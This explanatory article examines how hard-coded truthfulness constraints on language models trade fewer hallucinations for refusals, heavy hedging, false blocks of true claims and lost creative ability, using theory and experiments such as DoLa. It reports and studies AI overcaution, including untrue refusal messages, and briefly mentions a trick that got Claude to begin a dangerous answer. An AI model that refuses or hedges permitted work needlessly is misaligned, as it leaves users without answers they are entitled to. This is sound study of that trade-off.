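# Side effects of hard-coded truthfulness constraints on the usefulness of AI models

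## What truthfulness constraints are and where they act

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn statistical patterns from a huge body of text and use them to write replies to requests. Their text reads fluently whether or not it is accurate, and developers have tried many ways of keeping false statements out of it. One family of methods, truthfulness constraints, consists of fixed rules or mechanisms that suppress output when it looks possibly false. These constraints can prevent errors, but they can also withhold true statements, obscure plain answers with qualifications, or leave a model unable to write a decent short story. Developers have to weigh these side effects against the errors prevented.

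### How false statements get into the text

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything written so far. A separate procedure, the decoding method, picks one token, the token joins the text, and the model computes again. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

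P(w₁, …, w_T | W₀) = P(w₁ | W₀) × P(w₂ | w₁, W₀) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁, W₀)

Here W₀ is the request and w₁ to w_T are the tokens of the reply. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable ones. The formula has no term for truth. After a person's name and the words "was born in", some year will be quite probable even if the training text never gave that person's birth year, and the decoding method must still select a token.

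The result is usually called hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

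Some false answers are not guesses of this sort. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates errors of fact, which conflict with checkable knowledge of the world, from errors of faithfulness, which conflict with a document or instruction from the user. It also notes that a model can repeat a common human misconception with complete confidence. Constraints can miss such errors because many detectors look for disagreement among several answers to the same question, and the model may make the same mistake every time.

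Training reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it, and lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that a model made up. A developer who sells to hospitals or law firms may therefore want a strict accuracy rule that applies to every answer, even when a user keeps pushing the model to break it.

### Truthful systems and honest systems

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest early treatment of what such a rule should require. Evans and colleagues worried about AI systems that choose statements to serve some purpose, such as closing a sale, and deliver personalised versions to millions of people. They also hoped that reliable AI statements would let people use AI as a trusted go-between in a deal or build on its reports in research. For both reasons, they wanted a standard that an outsider could check.

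A truthful system, in their terms, is one that mostly succeeds in avoiding false statements. An honest system avoids asserting anything it does not believe. In their strictest form the definitions are:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

Honesty and truthfulness differ when a system's beliefs are wrong. A system that believes a mistaken birth year and reports it is honest but, on that point, untruthful. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as the standard, partly because a third party can compare a statement with the world, while nobody can reliably establish what a language model believes, or whether "believes" is even the right word. They also see a loophole in honesty. If training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can earn both rewards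 by coming to believe the falsehood.

Since no system gets everything right, the standard they propose forbids only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Feasibility depends on the information the system had, what AI at the time can understand, and the standards of the field. The system's reason for making a statement is irrelevant, but a statement with a better than even chance of being true can still fail if its wording suggests far more confidence than that. For example, flatly stating a made-up birth year for an obscure chemist would probably be negligent, because the system could have left the year out or admitted that it was unsure.

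Evans and colleagues note that a system could satisfy their definitions perfectly by stating nothing. They therefore propose raising both the chance that whatever the system states is true and the chance that it will state any given truth when asked. They compare these goals to soundness and completeness in logic. A truthfulness constraint acts directly only on soundness, and most of its side effects are losses of completeness.

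They also proposed a standard by which people would judge a system from outside, and their first suggestions for meeting it were curated training data and human feedback. A hard-coded constraint is another, blunter way to meet the standard.

### Where a constraint can act

Surveys classify the available methods differently. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists post-training, document retrieval, decoding control, verification, and response correction. Wang and colleagues, who cover methods applied after training, divide them into prompts, changes to the model's internal activations, and decoding methods. For studying side effects, it is more useful to sort constraints by how much text they suppress at once, because that determines what the user loses.

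Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Helena Brandvold, a chemist invented for this example, whose name appears in a few old sources. Without a truthfulness constraint, the model writes: "Helena Brandvold was a Norwegian chemist. She worked in Bergen, wrote her thesis on fish oils, won a national science prize in 1952 and died in 1979." The prize and the year of death are hallucinations, and the other three claims are true.

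A constraint on the next token changes the token probabilities before the decoding method picks one. It may contrast the outputs of different layers of the model or add a fixed direction to the activations (steering). The user sees an ordinary answer with no sign of the intervention. The prize might become "won recognition for her work", and the year of death might disappear or change to another wrong year. The problem at this level is that a single token is seldom true or false. "She died in" says nothing false about the date, but a time or place has to follow for the sentence to be grammatical. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related effect in the company's model Claude, after a trick had led it to begin a dangerous answer. Features that favour grammatical coherence led Claude to finish the sentence, and it refused only in the next one.

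Once the draft is complete, a claim filter splits it into single claims, scores each one with a program called a factuality classifier, and deletes those that score below a threshold. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a filter of this type that uses a statistical rule to set the threshold. Our user might now read: "Helena Brandvold was a Norwegian chemist. She worked in Bergen." The filter has removed both errors, along with the thesis, which was true but obscure enough to score badly. A stricter threshold might leave only "Helena Brandvold was a chemist", and at the strictest setting in Mohri and Hashimoto's formal scheme, the output makes no claims.

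A refusal trigger replaces the whole answer with a message such as "I can't provide information about this person." The trigger may be a list of names or phrases, or a learned score. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) favours a gate that blocks the answer before any output, because later checks run only after the false content exists. The difference matters little to the user if the later filter finishes before the text reaches the screen. It matters more that a gate removes accurate claims along with false ones, for example when an answer would contain three accurate claims and two false ones.

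*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on declining to answer, models the decision as a function r(x, y) of a request x and a draft answer y. Its value ranges from 0 (return the draft) to 1 (refuse) and depends on three scores: a(x), the degree to which the question has an answer; c(x, y), the model's confidence in the draft; and h, the fit of request and draft with human values. If any score is 0, then r = 1. If all of them are 1, then r = 0. For other cases, the designer chooses how to combine the scores, and an intermediate r means a partial refusal, such as an answer with a warning. Some systems then apply a threshold that turns every intermediate case into a full answer or a full refusal. Much of the rigidity of a hard-coded constraint comes from this threshold, because it removes the partial responses that would reflect degrees of doubt.

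The refusal message can itself be untrue. If the trigger replaces a mostly correct draft with "I have no information about this person," the user receives a false statement about the system. Evans and colleagues call such statements self-regarding, and note that without good tools for inspecting a model's internals, outsiders can judge them only by indirect evidence.

The softer alternative leaves the decision to the model. Developers can train it on examples where "I don't know" is the right reply, or instruct it to decline when unsure. The biography might then read: "Helena Brandvold seems to have been a Norwegian chemist who worked in Bergen. I'm not certain about her later career and would rather not guess at dates." Anthropic's account gives some idea of how this works inside Claude. A circuit that leads to declining is on by default, and features that respond to well-known names switch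 it off. Claude answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". A little-known scientist falls between those two cases. If the name is familiar to the model but nothing else about the person is, the circuit can still switch off, and Claude invents an answer. Trained abstention therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will decline when it should, but it allows some sensitivity to context, including whether the user wanted a fact or a story.

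### The side effects and how to measure them

Abstention, in the narrow sense, is declining to answer because the system does not know the answer well enough. Wen and colleagues also include refusals on grounds of harm. The narrow sense excludes these because a refusal to explain how to make a poison, for example, does not depend on whether the explanation would be accurate.

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim while still making it, such as "possibly" or "I am not certain". The line between hedging and abstention is not sharp. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to sort answers and instructs it to treat "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. Under that rule, a correct answer with a heavy caveat can be counted with refusals, so abstention rates from different studies are not always comparable.

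A false block is the suppression of output that was true or legitimate. In the Brandvold example the claim filter suppressed one of three true claims, and the refusal trigger suppressed all three. Coverage is the share of requests that still receive an answer with content. If a system gets 100 requests, refuses 30 and answers another 10 with text that tells the user nothing, its coverage is 60%. (Mohri and Hashimoto use "coverage" in the statistician's sense, for how often a set of candidate answers contains a correct one.)

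Those 10 empty replies are vacuous output, text that contains no error because it says nothing useful, such as "Helena Brandvold was active during her lifetime." Kalai and colleagues mention the limiting case, a model that never errs because it always outputs "I don't know." A test that counted only errors would give that model a perfect score, so an error rate means little without the coverage.

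Paralysis is coverage so low that the system is of little use for its task. How low that is depends on the task. A tool that checks drug doses might be worth having at 40% coverage if its answers are dependable, but a general assistant with the same coverage probably would not be.

Overcautious hedging can make answers worse without reducing coverage. Evans and colleagues foresaw that a standard that accepts any sufficiently qualified statement might lead to caveats around everything, much like the terms of service that customers ignore. They expected irritated users to push developers away from this. That seems plausible where developers can freely tune a model's wording, but less so under a fixed rule that allows hedged claims and blocks plain ones, because the model must then hedge to get its text through.

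Lost capability covers tasks such as fiction, hypotheticals and role-play, in which a good answer contains sentences that would be false as plain statements of fact. Evans and colleagues argue that a story introduced as a story contains no falsehoods in that context, which amounts to separating sincere from pretended assertion. A filter that splits the text into single claims and scores each one alone discards that context, so it would give "The dragon landed in Bergen in 1952" a low score as a claim about Norwegian history.

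### What the evidence can show

Mathematical results establish what no system of a given description can do, but they rest on idealised assumptions and seldom show how much a constraint will reduce a particular product's usefulness. Controlled experiments are better for that, because they run the same model with and without the constraint and can trace a fall in coverage to its cause. Their scoring needs care. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that, on its short factual questions, a valid answer counts as a failure if it is missing from the list of accepted wordings. Findings from an older model may also not apply to a current one.

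Measurements of released models describe the systems people use, but developers change many things between versions, so a rise in refusals is hard to attribute to any single change. User studies can test whether people mind the hedges and refusals or trust a system more because of them. Cases from public products can prove that a hard-coded block misfires outside the laboratory, and sometimes show how. But these cases usually become known because a user complained or a journalist noticed, so they are a poor guide to how often misfires happen.

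## Theoretical limits on avoiding errors while still giving answers

A system that may decline to answer can lower its error rate by declining more often, but it also withholds some answers that would have been right. In 1970 C. K. Chow published an analysis of this tradeoff, which the field calls the reject option, in machines that sort images or signals into classes. The machine accepts its most probable class if the probability exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise returns no class. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule gives a better tradeoff between errors and rejections.

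### The penalty behind a threshold

The same rule works for questions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Call that value the threshold t, solve for L, and the penalty that matches a threshold is

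L = t / (1 − t)

At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. A guess with confidence 0.8 then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain even though it would be right four times out of five.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at confidence 0.6 | At confidence 0.8 | At confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
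| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

If a model's confidence is 0.8 on each of 100 questions, and that confidence is accurate, a threshold of 0.9 withholds 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Suppose each right answer earns one point. Withholding them all is worthwhile if each error loses nine points, because the answers would have earned 80 points and lost 180. But a user who can check answers easily, and so loses only one point per error, ends up 60 points worse off.

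A hard-coded threshold therefore sets the same penalty for error for every user and question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. No single value of t suits both, and if a developer picks the value for lifts, the model will withhold many harmless and mostly correct answers about acronyms.

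The rule also requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and withheld answers when probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. Similarly, a language model might use one fixed threshold for dates and another for chemical formulas, which would be less crude than applying the same threshold to both.

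Errors in confidence can be large. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in each. With penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. Stronger models have come out since, but the result shows that telling a model the threshold doesn't make it apply the threshold correctly. An external mechanism that enforces t using the model's confidence would also let through errors it was meant to stop if that confidence is inflated. Raising t to compensate would block more correct answers as well.

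### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Abstaining always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero.

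They then checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine use this all-or-nothing grading. The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, and a poor reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" could easily score 3 or 4.

A developer who adds a truthfulness constraint and then runs the usual tests will see the scores fall even if the constraint is an improvement. Kalai and colleagues give an example from two OpenAI models. On the same 4,326 questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined almost none. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest, so it scores lower on accuracy alone. But when both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%,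 slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its errors rose to 76.7%. By declining, GPT-5-mini had given about 6 fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

They also tested a simple constraint on the four larger models. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. On ordinary questions that stated no scoring rule, GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. Claude Opus 4.5's right answers fell from 37% to 34%, and its wrong answers from about 30% to about 20%. Across the four models, the constraint avoided between two and four errors for each right answer lost. It would be worthwhile even if an error did only about half as much harm as a right answer does good, but it lowers all four models' scores on an accuracy leaderboard.

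Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, such as "Answer only if you are > t confident", with the matching penalty for errors. One model can then do well at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model scores better under some penalties and a bold one under others. They concede that people using a chatbot rarely state a confidence threshold, so even a model that adapts perfectly to stated penalties might still have to guess how much an error would matter to the person asking. A fixed constraint doesn't adjust for this, so it can only be right on average.

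### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Training itself causes some errors. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated language model must hallucinate at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no falsehoods. A calibrated language model produces statements of a given probability about as often as they occur in real text, much as it rains on about 30% of the days when a good weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

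The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this result to models that receive requests and can say "I don't know". Its central inequality, in the version without requests, is

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements / wrong statements) − miscalibration

The sorting error comes from a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. The test labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off of 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. A falsehood may be above the cut-off, in which case the model has a real chance of producing it. A valid statement may also be below the cut-off. If many are, low-probability statements make up a sizeable share of real text, and a calibrated model will produce such statements about as often. For something like a birthday, most of these will be wrong,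 because there are 364 wrong dates and only one right date.

Birthdays also give a way to estimate how often these errors occur. A model can learn a fact with no pattern behind it only from a text that states it. For a similar problem, Alan Turing used the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next item will be entirely new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, around 20% of the birthdays the model is asked for will be ones it never saw, and a calibrated model gets nearly all of those wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms, which lower the 20% to about 19% for a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples. Country capitals, by contrast, appear often in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

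The bound applies to a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Later training can deliberately break calibration. A model that abstains is no longer calibrated, because it replies "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In a plain-language summary of the paper, they conclude that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

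The database system is a valid counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but its coverage is zero outside its fixed list of questions and its arithmetic. It therefore proves that a system can avoid all hallucination, but gives little indication of how much coverage a useful system could keep while doing so. Pretrained models tend to have well-calibrated confidence on multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. A developer who applies the reject option to a finished product may therefore have to rely on less accurate probabilities than the pretrained model provided.

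### The base-rate problem

A claim filter can also block more true claims than false ones when most claims are true, just as screening healthy people for a rare disease can produce more false alarms than correct diagnoses. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and a factuality classifier is right 90% of the time on true and false claims alike. The filter blocks 45 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones. The error rate of the surviving text drops from 5% to about 0.6%, but about two thirds of the blocked claims were true.

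The filter removed 95 true claims and 45 false ones, so it is a net benefit only if a false claim does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a true claim does good. A penalty of 2.1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.68 in the formula above, which is also the share of blocked claims that were true.

If a developer keeps the same classifier as a model improves, it blocks more true claims for each false one it catches. Suppose the classifier blocks 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims from a weak model that is wrong 30% of the time, it blocks 270 false claims and 70 true ones. With a strong model that is wrong 1% of the time, it blocks 9 false claims and 99 true ones, or eleven true claims for every error. This calculation holds the classifier's accuracy fixed, which may be unfair, since classifiers improve too. But the errors that remain in a strong model are likely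 to be subtler and harder for a classifier to catch.

Small error rates add up in long answers. Suppose a better classifier wrongly blocks only 2% of true claims. The probability that it blocks nothing in an answer with 20 true claims is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about a third of correct answers of that length lose something. A claim filter would delete a sentence or so from each of these answers, while a refusal trigger that fires on any flagged claim would block them entirely. To leave 95% of correct 20-claim answers intact, the classifier could wrongly block no more than about one true claim in 400.

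This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, but they probably cluster, because a classifier that wrongly rejects one claim about an obscure chemist will tend to reject the next one too. The average loss would still be 0.4 claims per answer, but more answers would lose nothing and the rest would lose more. Most of the loss would then fall on users who ask about obscure subjects, for which they have the fewest other sources.

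Developers also can't count on building a much better classifier. In the inequality above, a model errs because its probabilities separate true statements from false ones poorly, and a classifier trained on the same text has no information about a birthday that the text never mentions. It can recognise that the topic is obscure, but not that the date is wrong. Conformal filters such as Mohri and Hashimoto's can guarantee a chosen error rate even with a poor classifier, but they have to delete more true text when the classifier is worse.

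### Generation in the limit

The results so far are about answers to particular questions. In a separate line of work, theorists study whether a system that learns only from examples can avoid errors and still be able to produce everything that is correct. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan framed this problem in 2024 as a game called generation in the limit.

In this game, a "language" is an infinite set of strings, each a finite sequence of symbols. Both players know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly chooses one of them, the target K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string of K eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must output one that the opponent hasn't yet shown. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K. When the game is used to model hallucination, K represents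 the set of all true statements, and an output outside K is a falsehood.

E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed decades ago that for most collections of languages, no algorithm can identify which one is K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed, surprisingly, that an algorithm can still generate strings from K for any list of candidates, even an infinite one, as long as the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

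Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers and, for each whole number, the set that lacks only that one. The opponent has revealed a million numbers, but not 7. K may lack 7, or the opponent may be saving it for later. The algorithm can't tell which, however many examples it sees without 7, so it can't identify K. But it can generate from K by always naming the number one above the largest example so far. If K lacks a number, the algorithm can't name it once a larger example has appeared, so it eventually stops making errors.

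That strategy is safe because it avoids every doubtful case. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm takes a similar approach. It builds a chain of candidates, each contained in the one before, with K somewhere along the chain. Every candidate after K is contained in K, so strings from far down the chain are safe. As the algorithm sees more examples, it stops making errors, but its output becomes less varied. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed this loss and asked whether it could be avoided.

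*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that no generator in a very broad class can have full breadth and also avoid errors, for any collection of languages in which identifying the target language K is impossible. A generator has breadth if it can output every string of K that it hasn't seen in training. Most collections meet the theorem's condition.

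The idea of the proof is that such a generator could be used to identify K, which Gold and Angluin ruled out. If the generator's possible outputs, together with the examples already seen, make up exactly K, then one can go through the candidates in order, compare each with the generator on more and more strings, and discard those that disagree. Eventually the first remaining candidate is K. The argument requires a way to test whether a given string is among the generator's possible outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this test exists for any generator that writes one token at a time with a finite amount of computation per token, which includes today's language models, even those connected to a code interpreter.

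In the whole-number example, the opponent withholds 7 and keeps revealing other numbers. If the generator never drops 7 from its possible outputs, the opponent never reveals it, so 7 is not in K and the generator can err forever. If the generator does drop 7, it is missing a member of K, because the opponent then reveals 7 and starts withholding another number. If this cycle repeats forever, K is the set of all whole numbers, and the generator has fallen short of full breadth infinitely many times.

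Kalavasis and colleagues also tried weaker requirements. One of them, approximate breadth, lets the generator miss any finite number of K's strings. The impossibility result still holds, but only for generators that eventually settle on a fixed set of possible outputs. In the whole-number game, a generator that never settles can meet the weaker requirement. If it can output any number above the largest example so far, it misses only finitely many members of K at any moment, and after some point it makes no errors. So the theorem does not rule out systems that keep changing as they learn, at least in easy collections like this one.

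The result is more encouraging when the learner also sees negative examples, which are strings labelled as lying outside K. Error-free generation with full breadth then becomes possible for every countable list of candidates. In the example, a single label marking 7 as outside K settles the question, and until one arrives the generator can safely assume that nothing is missing. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback after pretraining can reduce hallucination without making output repetitive. This gives developers some reason to prefer corrections that show a model where the boundary lies over a rule that keeps it far from the boundary. However, the theorem assumes correct labels, and human raters and factuality classifiers both mislabel true statements as false.

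### Allowing some errors

Real systems keep making mistakes, so a standard that forbids all errors after some point may be the wrong one to study. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow errors to continue forever and limit only their rate, the share of steps at which the algorithm outputs something wrong. Unlike Kalavasis and colleagues, they measure breadth as the fraction of K that the algorithm outputs over the whole run.

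For the collections in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, the trade-off is much milder when breadth is measured over time than when full breadth is required at each moment, which can be impossible. Panigrahi and colleagues cite a recent result by Kleinberg and Wei that an algorithm can generate from every such collection with only finitely many errors and a breadth of at least one half. No algorithm can guarantee more than one half, because it may not repeat the opponent's examples, which in the worst case make up the other half of K.

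The new results concern larger, uncountable collections of languages. The first example uses an infinite tree in which every node has two children. The top node holds one string, each node on the next level holds two, each on the level below that holds three, and so on. A target language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the top. Once the opponent reveals any string from a node, the algorithm can safely output the node's other strings. When these run out, it has to guess which way the path turns, and the opponent can always choose the other way. The algorithm therefore never stops making errors, but they become rarer as the nodes hold more strings. Using up 100 nodes takes at least 5,050 steps, an error rate of about 2%, and using up 1,000 takes at least 500,500, a rate of about 0.2%.

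No algorithm can generate from this collection with finitely many errors, but one can do so with an error rate that shrinks towards zero. The game doesn't allow the algorithm to abstain. If it did, the algorithm could avoid all errors by abstaining whenever it detected that it had no safe string left, and the share of steps at which it abstained would shrink towards zero. Abstaining would therefore barely reduce usefulness in this setting. In real models, it reduces usefulness largely because they can't detect exactly when they are guessing.

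Panigrahi and colleagues also show that error rate and breadth can be independent limits. For every error rate above zero and every breadth up to one half, there is a collection on which an algorithm can reach exactly that pair but can't improve either number, even by accepting a worse value for the other. This goes against the common view that safety and usefulness always trade off against each other. A stricter rule might sometimes remove answers without reducing errors. These collections were built to have this property, though, and nobody has shown that factual knowledge has a similar structure.

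### From formal languages to deployed models

The theorems on generation in the limit are easy to over-read, because no product needs full breadth as Kalavasis and colleagues define it. A generator lacks full breadth if there is even one unseen string of K that it cannot produce, and it fails on errors if it has any chance of producing a string outside K. An assistant that never mentioned one minor chemist and made one error in a billion answers would still be very good despite failing on both counts.

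Breadth is also different from coverage. The generator in these games chooses its own subjects, so it can avoid errors by sticking to safe ones forever. But a user who asks about a particular person gains nothing from true statements about somebody else, so the games overstate how useful cautious systems are. A model could keep half of K in its repertoire and still have poor coverage if people ask about the missing half.

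"From some point on" may mean after ten examples or after more text than anyone will ever write. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, without the demand for breadth, the chance of ending up with a generator that makes errors can fall exponentially as random training examples accumulate. But the constants in that result depend on the unknown distribution of the examples, so we can't use it to calculate the chance for a given model and amount of text.

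The impossibility results describe learners that see only correct examples. A deployed system can look up a birth date in a register or learn from a user's complaint that the date was wrong, and both add information about which statements belong to K. The theorems still apply to a constraint that works only from patterns in correct text. For most collections, such a constraint can't remove every possible error and leave every correct statement available. How many errors and correct statements it removes depends on the share of drafts that are false, how often the detector misjudges each kind of claim, and the subjects people ask about, none of which the theorems specify.

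## Experiments on constraints applied while text is generated

A constraint on the next token usually acts on every token of every answer, without ever checking a finished claim. Researchers have measured the side effects of such constraints in controlled experiments.

Most of these experiments use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person (there is no need to wait). When the model writes its own answers, a second model judges whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a fall in informativeness shows part of the usefulness lost to a constraint.

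### How DoLa contrasts layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, and normally computes token probabilities only from the last layer's output. Applying the same step to an earlier layer shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) noticed that predictions of names and dates keep changing up to the last few layers, while predictions of words like "was" and "the" settle about halfway. They took the late changes as a sign that the model was adding factual knowledge. Their method, decoding by contrasting layers, favours tokens whose probability rises in the later layers.

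For each new token, DoLa first chooses an early layer by comparing the final layer's probabilities with those of several candidate layers and taking the candidate that differs most. It measures this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The candidates are every second layer within one section of the model's layers, and the developer chooses that section by testing it on sample questions.

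DoLa then gives each token x a score, the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities:

score(x) = log( q_final(x) / q_early(x) )

DoLa then rules out any token whose final-layer probability is less than a fixed fraction of the top token's. Chuang and colleagues set this fraction to 0.1. DoLa converts the remaining scores into probabilities, and the decoding method uses these to pick the next token.

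Suppose a user asks for the capital of Washington state. The final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.35 and "Olympia" 0.30, so greedy decoding would wrongly answer "Seattle". The early layer gives "Seattle" 0.30 and "Olympia" 0.05. "Spokane" is unlikely in both layers, and every other token falls below the cutoff of 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035.

| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | Score | New probability |
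|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Olympia | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.84 |
| Spokane | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 | 3.00 | 0 (below the cutoff) |

The contrast picks "Olympia". Without the cutoff, it would have picked "Spokane", because tiny probabilities can produce huge ratios. The cutoff also protects easy words. If the final layer gives "the" a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach the cutoff of 0.095, so DoLa chooses "the" even though its probability barely changed between layers.

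DoLa gives a higher score to tokens whose probability rises late, whether or not they are true. If a made-up year of death for Helena Brandvold becomes the model's top choice only in its last layers, DoLa makes that year more likely too.

### What DoLa does to answers

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA and compared DoLa with contrastive decoding, an older method that subtracts the predictions of a smaller model instead of an early layer. The smaller model was LLaMA-7B, where 7B means 7 billion parameters. These are the results for three of the sizes on TruthfulQA:

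| Model | Decoding | Truthful | Informative | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Ordinary | 30.4% | 96.3% | 2.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | DoLa | 42.1% | 98.3% | 0.6% |
| LLaMA-33B | Ordinary | 62.5% | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-33B | Contrastive | 81.5% | 45.0% | 62.7% |
| LLaMA-65B | Ordinary | 50.2% | 84.5% | 19.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | DoLa | 54.3% | 94.7% | 4.8% |
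| LLaMA-65B | Contrastive | 75.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% |

DoLa made the models decline less often. With LLaMA-33B it lowered truthfulness, because the model attempted many questions it had previously declined. Per 100 questions, it gave about 17 more answers that were both true and informative, and about 6 more false ones. This is a net benefit unless a false answer does nearly three times as much harm as a true and informative one does good. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, the model declined to comment under ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it wrongly answered that red shoes make it harder to hide.

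Contrastive decoding had the opposite effect and made LLaMA-33B somewhat more likely to decline to answer. Chuang and colleagues suspect this happened because their prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply. The larger model follows instructions better than the smaller one, so subtracting the smaller model's predictions exaggerates the difference. Contrastive decoding also lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 51.2% to 44.0%, while DoLa raised it to 54.0%.

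DoLa's side effects looked small in these tests. Models using it sometimes repeated earlier sentences in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a repetition penalty. Decoding was 1% to 8% slower. But on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, DoLa reduced accuracy in choosing the correct continuation of a news text from four options. Accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, slightly worse than random guessing.

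Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retested DoLa on ten models from seven families, and most of the benefit disappeared. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, Pythia and the original LLaMA improved. Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo scored the same with DoLa as without it, to two decimal places. Qwen 2 72B, the largest model tested, ranked the true answer first on 39% of questions with DoLa, down from 44% without it.

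They also found that the original scoring had exaggerated the gains. Chuang and colleagues had skipped a normalisation step in this one test because the scores were higher without it, but skipping it can raise an answer's score because of its length. With the step restored, the probability that LLaMA-7B assigned to true answers rose from 0.41 to 0.52, instead of to 0.64.

Da Silva and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the failures. In the models they examined, true and false answers start to gain probability at the same layer, so an early layer does little to help distinguish them. Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose the layer, for example in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026).

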